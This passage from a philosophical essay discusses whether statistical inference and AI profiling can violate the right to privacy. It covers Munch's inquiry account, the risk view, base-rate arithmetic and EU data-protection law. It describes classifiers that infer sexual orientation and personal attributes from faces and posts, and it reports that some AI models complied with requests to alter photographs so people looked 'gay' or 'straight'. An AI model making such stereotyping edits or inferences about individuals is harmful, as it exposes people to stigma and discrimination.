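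In a third case, Sophia buys an X-ray device to spy on Miranda but never uses it. Munch agrees with Thomson that acquiring the power to look is not yet a violation, and holds that Sophia has acquired only the means to inquire. This line may be hard to draw, because Munch also says that an inquiry can last a long time and include many smaller activities, such as going to the library to search for books. Going to a shop to buy an X-ray device might then count as part of an inquiry too. Munch replies that inquiry begins when someone begins to gather evidence. This gives the right result for Sophia, but makes it harder to classify someone who is still on the way to the library.

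### What the account implies for predictions

Munch lists "making inferences" among the activities that can be part of an inquiry. B's prediction about A's union card would therefore count as inquiry, as would Tim's attempt to find out how Jones votes. That doesn't show that either violated a right, because inquiry is only a necessary condition for a violation on Munch's account. The account leaves open which inquiries are wrong, so a defender of the Inference Principle could accept it and still say that inquiries using legitimately obtained information are never wrong.

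The account weakens one reason for thinking that predictions can't violate the right, which is that statistics don't provide knowledge. If Barrack can violate Dough's right without learning anything, then B doesn't need to gain knowledge to violate A's. The same is true for colleagues who carry no card, since B inquired into their affairs just as much as into A's.

It may also help with Mainz's objection about the driveway. A Tim who can't help noticing what the truck suggests isn't trying to answer a question, whereas the Tim who trains a model to find out how Jones votes clearly is. We could then object to the second without expecting the first to avoid noticing. We could also assess the second Tim's project as a whole rather than step by step. Downloading public data is innocent enough, but we might judge it differently if it is part of an attempt to find out something that is none of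 Tim's business.

However, Munch concedes something that blurs this distinction. In an example from Andrei Marmor, Bob is playing with a new X-ray machine and points it at what he takes to be a bare wall in Mary's house. Marmor thinks that Bob inadvertently violates Mary's right to privacy, though he isn't trying to find anything out. Munch responds by widening the account to include steps that *could* form part of an inquiry, and compares the two kinds of case to intentional and negligent killing. But drawing an inference could also form part of an inquiry. The Tim who can't help himself might therefore violate the right after all, and Munch would need some other reason to excuse him, such as that he wasn't negligent.

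The inquiry account is also in tension with Munch's earlier claim about belief. In the *Analysis* article, he says that states such as knowing are not natural candidates for violating rights, and that this is one reason why Thomson's remark about simply knowing "sounds about right". Three years earlier he had argued against that remark. The two positions are partly compatible, since weighing evidence and drawing a conclusion are things people do, and a duty not to *form* a belief could be a duty not to finish an inquiry. It is harder to see how continuing to hold a belief could be an inquiry. The simplest way to reconcile the two positions may be the one Munch offered in the dissertation, to keep the duty to suspend judgment but stop calling its breach a violation of privacy.

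### Risk, power and the use of examples

Björn Lundgren (2021) had already proposed a different solution to the problem of the unwatched camera in *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*. Lundgren argued that the right to privacy includes a right that others not put one's privacy at substantial risk. By this account, Barrack violates Dough's right because he could easily watch the footage. Munch objects that this relies on a controversial view of rights in general, and that it fails if Shoshana reasons so badly that she has almost no chance of learning anything from the diary.

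In *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy*, Lundgren (2026) rejects the inquiry account and defends the risk view. On this view there is little puzzle, because other rights work the same way. For example, we might say that a man who fires a gun into a crowd violates people's right to safety even if he hits no one. Lundgren also thinks we can learn little about the nature of privacy, or of the right to it, from our verdicts about which cases are violations.

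The risk view doesn't settle what to say about statistics, because the answer depends on what counts as losing privacy. If people lose privacy only when others come to know something about them, and statistics can't provide knowledge, then B's prediction may not put A's privacy at risk. If a well-founded high credence is enough, B's prediction causes a loss of privacy rather than just risking one. The view may also have trouble with Sophia, since buying an X-ray device to spy on Miranda seems to put Miranda's privacy at some risk. Whether this is a problem for the view depends largely on how great a risk must be to count as substantial.

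The philosopher Carissa Véliz would accept that Sophia violates Miranda's right, at least as Munch reads her. Véliz holds that the right is to *robust* privacy, and that someone can violate it by getting into a position to invade another person's privacy, intending to do so. Munch thinks this makes the right too broad. In the master's thesis *The Epistemology of Privacy*, Hernández (2025) defends Véliz by imagining a neighbour who points an X-ray machine at someone's wall and finds that the machine doesn't work. Hernández thinks the neighbour violates the right to privacy and that Munch would have to deny it. But Munch can agree, because trying to look through the wall is already an inquiry. Hernández later uses Munch's notion of inquiry in the thesis, and leaves statistical inference to further research.

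Much of this dispute depends on whether readers share an intuition about an unused device. Powell accepts that thought experiments may be a suitable way to define the concept of privacy, but thinks we should define the *right* to privacy by considering the values that underpin it. For Powell, these values are autonomy, non-domination and the capacity for relationships, and they favour a right to control over one's privacy. This control includes the ability to keep information from others and some claims to disclose it where one chooses.

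Thomson used the example of the idle X-ray device to argue against defining the right in terms of control. The example seems less decisive if the right is based on non-domination, because Miranda is at Sophia's mercy as soon as Sophia owns the device. Miranda might reasonably object to that even if Sophia never switches it on.

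## What the argument implies for AI profiling

### What machines can infer

B needs only one statistic about one workplace to predict what is in A's briefcase. Machine learning can find many such statistics, including ones nobody would have thought to look for. As an example, Munch and Mainz cite a study that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski first circulated in 2017. Wang and Kosinski trained a classifier on more than 35,000 dating-website photographs of people who had stated their sexual orientation. It could often distinguish gay people from straight people by their faces, with a best accuracy of 91 percent for men and 83 percent for women.

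The 91 percent figure is easy to misread because it comes from comparing pairs of men, one gay and one straight. Kosinski and Wang explain in *Author Note*, their commentary on the study, that the classifier picked out the gay man in 91 percent of pairs, where guessing would succeed in 50 percent. Nobody supplies such pairs outside a laboratory, so they also describe a group of 1,000 men of whom 70 are gay. Of the 100 men the classifier rated most likely to be gay, 47 were, as were nine of its top ten. Labelling all 1,000 men straight would be correct for 93 percent of them but would provide no information about any individual.

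There is also some doubt about what the classifier detected. The gay men in the sample tended to have less facial hair, for instance, and the straight men were more likely to wear baseball caps. Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation* describes a reanalysis in which answers to a few yes-or-no questions about how people presented themselves predicted their orientation almost as well as the software did.

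Some current AI models mostly decline to make this guess. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) gave 150 photographs to a Gemini and a GPT model and asked whether each person was gay or straight, and both models consistently refused. When shown two people and asked which was more likely to be gay, essentially the task behind the 91 percent, the models refused more than nine times out of ten. But both complied with requests to alter a photograph so that the person in it looked "gay" or "straight".

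Language models can also infer personal traits from what people write. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns someone's posts into a network of linked facts and uses it to predict attributes such as age, income and occupation. The system was right 86.7 percent of the time on SynthPAI, a standard test with eight attributes, and 84.6 percent on a second dataset. It cited supporting posts for over 98 percent of its predictions. Khan and colleagues want people to be able to delete or reword the few posts that reveal these attributes instead of their whole history.

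According to *SPARC* (2026), language models playing invented characters wrote the more than 7,800 comments in SynthPAI, so the 86.7 percent measures how often the system recovered details that researchers had assigned to fictional people. The researchers used fictional people because of privacy concerns. An earlier team tested language models on 520 real Reddit profiles and found that the models could infer personal information without having memorised it, but did not release the profiles because they were too sensitive. Success also varies widely between attributes. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), which tested six models on invented profiles with both text and images, income was among the hardest to infer.

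Such systems sometimes rely on more than naked statistical evidence. If A had complained online about the cost of union dues, a model that cited the complaint to predict A's union membership would be using something A would probably not have written without being a member. If the model relied on A's job and taste in music, it would only be using what is common among similar people. Munch's argument matters most in this second case. In the first, nobody can excuse the prediction by pointing to the weakness of statistics, and one can criticise it without the symmetry thesis. The dispute would be about waiver, as it was with Annabel's genome.

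### How much a prediction proves

Munch's condition that the X-ray and the prediction have similar probative value is harder to satisfy than a figure like 86.7 percent suggests. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5 percent of 10,000 people have some trait, and that a tool correctly classifies 90 percent of those who have it and 90 percent of those who don't. The same arithmetic applies to any uncommon trait.

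| | Has the trait | Lacks the trait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 950 | 1,400 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 1,400 people, and 450 of them have the trait. Someone who knows only that the tool has flagged a person should therefore have a credence of about 0.32, not 0.9, that the person has the trait. This is still much higher than their initial credence of 0.05.

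An X-ray device with the same error rates would do no better if B pointed it at 10,000 briefcases, 5 percent of which contained a union card, so the arithmetic doesn't reveal a difference between the two kinds of evidence. But we usually imagine that someone who looks into a briefcase or reads a diary ends up almost certain. For a flag to justify even a credence of 0.9 in the example, the tool would have to be right about 99.4 percent of the time. The odds that a person has the trait start at 1 to 19. To raise them to 9 to 1, a flag must be 171 times as likely for someone who has the trait as for someone who lacks it. With 90 percent accuracy, it is only nine times as likely. The briefcase example avoids the problem because most of A's colleagues carry a card.

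A tool's predictions can be more reliable if it flags fewer people. Nine of the ten men at the top of Kosinski and Wang's list were gay, so for those ten the prediction might be comparable to a fairly reliable look. But flagging only those ten misses 61 of the 70 gay men. So whether the symmetry thesis applies to a tool may depend on where its user sets the threshold, and the thesis could apply to only some of the people the tool is used on.

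None of this refutes the thesis, but it means the thesis hardly applies to a flag that indicates a 0.32 probability of having the trait. Such a flag can still do a lot of damage. Suppose a manager thinks promoting someone with the trait is three times as bad as wrongly passing over someone without it. That manager will pass over anyone whose probability of having the trait is above 0.25, which includes all 1,400 people the tool flags.

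If privacy violations are wrong because they risk later harm, as one of the accounts Munch uses holds, there is a reason to object to this profiling whether or not the evidence is as good as an X-ray, but the comparison with an X-ray doesn't supply that reason. It is less clear that all 1,400 people flagged have a complaint about *privacy*. The 450 flagged correctly lose a promotion because of something they may have wanted to conceal, but the 950 flagged wrongly lose it because of something that isn't true of them, and they might describe this as unfair treatment rather than exposure. Munch's later inquiry account makes room for a privacy complaint from the 950, and even from the 8,600 whom the tool cleared.

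The example also raises a difficulty for credal privacy. Anyone who knows that 5 percent of these people have the trait has a well-founded credence of 0.95 that any given one of them does not. Hardly anyone would call that a loss of privacy. A defender of credal privacy needs to explain why it isn't one, perhaps by saying that privacy is lost only through credences that single a person out from the rest of the group, or only through those about things people have reason to hide.

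### Who does wrong

A prediction about A usually depends on many people. Some share the data, someone trains a model on it, and someone else applies the model to A. Munch and Mainz consider the people who share data, starting with an example about identical twins. Peter takes a genetic test, learns that he has a hereditary predisposition to a heart disease, and posts the news on social media. His twin Carl took a similar test years ago but told nobody, because anyone who knew his result would also know Peter's. Carl is furious because everyone can now work out his result from Peter's post.

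Both twins appeal to the right to privacy. Peter says it lets him share information about himself, and Carl says it protects him from others accessing his. Their situation is a privacy dependency, in which information one person shares lets others infer something about another. Statistical prediction creates such dependencies on a much larger scale. A Republican who posts a photograph of their pickup truck gives others a reason to guess how they vote, and also helps establish a correlation that someone can use to guess how other owners of the same truck vote.

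Munch and Mainz leave open whether Peter wrongs Carl, but they argue that even if he does, the same isn't true of most sharing. They rely on Bolinger's principle about access to the facts that shape our duties. Suppose Miles is worried about his brother's odd behaviour and mentions it to a friend, careful to reveal nothing about his brother's health. The friend has read a lot of medical papers and works out what is wrong. If Miles had a duty not to share anything that would allow such an inference, he has broken it, though he had no good way of knowing what his friend could infer. People who stay silent also lose something. Someone in Peter's position might keep his news to himself for his brother's sake, when the person he wanted to tell didn't know he had a brother.

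Munch and Mainz conclude that people generally do not wrong others by sharing information about themselves that lets someone infer things about those others, and do not give up any rights against inference by sharing it. The alternative they reject would share the burden more evenly by saying that people also waive their right over whatever can be inferred about them from what they share. Miles would have to answer for unforeseeable inferences about his brother, and his brother would have to accept unforeseeable inferences from what he says himself. Munch and Mainz agree that it would be unfair to hold only one side responsible, but they think that holding everyone responsible would only make more people answer for inferences they can't foresee. When Milton tells his friend Miriam where he went on holiday, he can't tell what else she will be able to work out, so it would be harsh to treat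 him as having permitted all of it.

Genetic data are the exception, because it is common knowledge in the philosophical sense that they reveal things about relatives. People know this, and they know that others know it. So Peter can't claim not to know what his test implies about Carl. Munch and Mainz expect few other exceptions. That expectation may become harder to defend as people learn what language models can infer from ordinary posts, though people can know that a model can infer something without knowing what it will infer or about whom.

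The paper is consistent with Munch's earlier 2021 article if we read it as limiting only the duties of people who share information. The two seem to conflict because the formal version of the paper's argument concludes that the right to exclude others from personal information can't plausibly be interpreted as restricting access by inference. Taken by itself, this would mean that A has no right against B's prediction. But the premises only cover people like Miles, who can't read their listeners' minds, whereas B knows what B is trying to infer. Munch and Mainz also say that they have argued neither for nor against rights against inference, and suggest that people who routinely exploit privacy dependencies may have duties not to.

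B, however, may not know whether A minds, or whether A's union membership is a secret. But B can decline to make the prediction while in doubt, which is usually a much smaller sacrifice than never mentioning one's brother.

It is less clear what duty the trainer of a model has. Munch and Mainz allow that the owners of an anonymised database may have a duty to reduce the risk that others will identify people in it, because professionals in the field can be expected to know about that risk. The same reasoning would apply to a company that builds a tool specifically to predict sexual orientation, since the company knows what the tool is for. It applies less easily to the developer of a general language model, who can test what the model infers but can't foresee every question users will ask it.

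There is also a difference between discovering a pattern and applying it to someone. Wang and Kosinski already knew the stated orientation of the people whose photographs they used, so they were not trying to find it out. They insist that they did not build a privacy-invading tool and only tested what existing face recognition software made possible. On the inquiry account, someone who later runs such a classifier on a stranger's photograph would be the more obvious candidate for having violated a right, though the researchers could still bear some responsibility for making that easier. Munch and Mainz similarly say that people who knowingly contribute data to privacy-invading algorithms may do wrong by helping, but that this is a different wrong from violating someone's privacy.

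### Other views of prediction

Many computer scientists who work on privacy would disagree about where the problem lies. Differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics, adds random noise so that the results reveal very little about any one person in the data. Formally, changing one person's record can change the probability of any given result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. The US Census Bureau adopted the method for the 2020 census. Critics showed that they could predict the ethnicity of voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses about as accurately with the protected data as with data from the 2010 census, and concluded that the method might not protect privacy.

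Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that the critics had misunderstood what the method is supposed to prevent. Medical research has established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr. S smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk of the disease. Researchers established the link before he was born, so they could hardly have violated his privacy by doing so. Bun and colleagues write that "to conclude otherwise is to define science to be a privacy attack."

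Munch can accept this as far as it concerns the research. B's colleagues in the statistics department wrong nobody by finding out how many people in a profession join unions, and A's record need not be in their data. But Bun and colleagues also defend applying the pattern to an individual. They point out that a prediction of ethnicity depends on a person's name and address and changes if the person moves house. This is close to the observation that statistical evidence lacks sensitivity, but that lack makes no difference to a manager who discriminates on the basis of the prediction. Differential privacy gives people a good assurance that taking part in a census won't leave them worse off, but it can't protect them from what others learn about people like them.

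Rainer Mühlhoff goes much further than Munch in the other direction. According to Mühlhoff's *Predictive privacy*, predicting personal information about someone without their knowledge or against their will violates their predictive privacy if it could lead to unequal treatment, whether or not the prediction is accurate. The 950 people whom the tool wrongly flags therefore have the same complaint as the 450 it flags correctly, which is a clear advantage over an argument that depends on equal probative value. Mühlhoff argues that such predictions cross a "prediction gap" from knowledge about a population to a bet on one person.

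That diagnosis is less convincing than the definition. Someone who knows the figures in the table and has a credence of 0.32 about a person the tool has flagged makes no error in reasoning. The mistake would be to treat 0.32 as a yes. If the objection is to unequal treatment, it doesn't depend on the claim that the reasoning is bad, and it would also apply to predictions that are almost certain to be right.

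Mühlhoff also thinks that individuals should not always be free to decide what data they disclose, because the minority of Facebook users who state their sexual orientation make it possible to predict everyone else's. This seems to conflict with Munch and Mainz's defence of people who share, though less so if the restrictions fall on companies. Mühlhoff wants to limit what companies may do with large collections of anonymised data, and Munch and Mainz suggest that we may collectively owe it to each other to regulate privacy dependencies, roughly as states regulate other activities that burden third parties.

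Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), propose a legal remedy that would regulate prediction without forbidding it. It would apply to "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, and those that are hard to verify but are used for important decisions. Before drawing one, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. People could then challenge unreasonable inferences.

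The requirement of accuracy would help the 950 more than the 450, since a more accurate tool exposes the 450 more reliably. If Munch is right, accuracy can even make a prediction more like an X-ray, so people who really have the trait have to be protected by the requirement that the inference itself be acceptable. Wachter and Mittelstadt also complained that the EU's Court of Justice had confined data protection law mainly to whether organisations obtain and process their data legitimately, leaving people little say over the conclusions. Mainz's Inference Principle implies roughly the same position for morality.

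The law on sensitive data has since changed somewhat. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to process data that reveal, for example, health, sexual orientation or trade union membership, unless an exception applies. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that the ban covers data from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name. It is less clear how far the ruling extends to a mere probability, like B's 0.85. The European Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR, partly to make it easier to use sensitive data in developing and operating AI. In comments that the Council of the EU compiled in March 2026, Latvia objected to an exemption for a single technology. The digital rights group EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed that a Council draft had dropped proposed changes to the definition of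 personal data and to the rules on automated decisions. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026), the EU institutions had not reached political agreement on the GDPR amendments by mid-2026.

The philosopher Thomas Ploug thinks the GDPR leaves a gap that a new right should fill. In *The Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling*, he argues that nobody should use AI to profile people from publicly available data without their explicit, informed consent. His examples include models that predict depression from Instagram photographs and tweets, and his main reasons are that such profiling exposes people to social control and stigma. Munch relies on similar harms, but Ploug treats AI profiling as a special case, whereas Munch's argument would apply equally if B drew the inference by hand from a table of figures.

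Holm raised two objections, which Ploug rejects in *People Should Have a Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling* (2023). One is that people sometimes have reason to prefer social control that relies on accurate AI predictions. This has some force for the 950, who would be better off with a more accurate tool if the manager is going to discriminate anyway, but none for the 450. The other is that the right burdens people unfairly because it allows them to consent. This could happen if most people without the trait agreed to profiling, since a manager could then take a refusal as evidence that someone had it.
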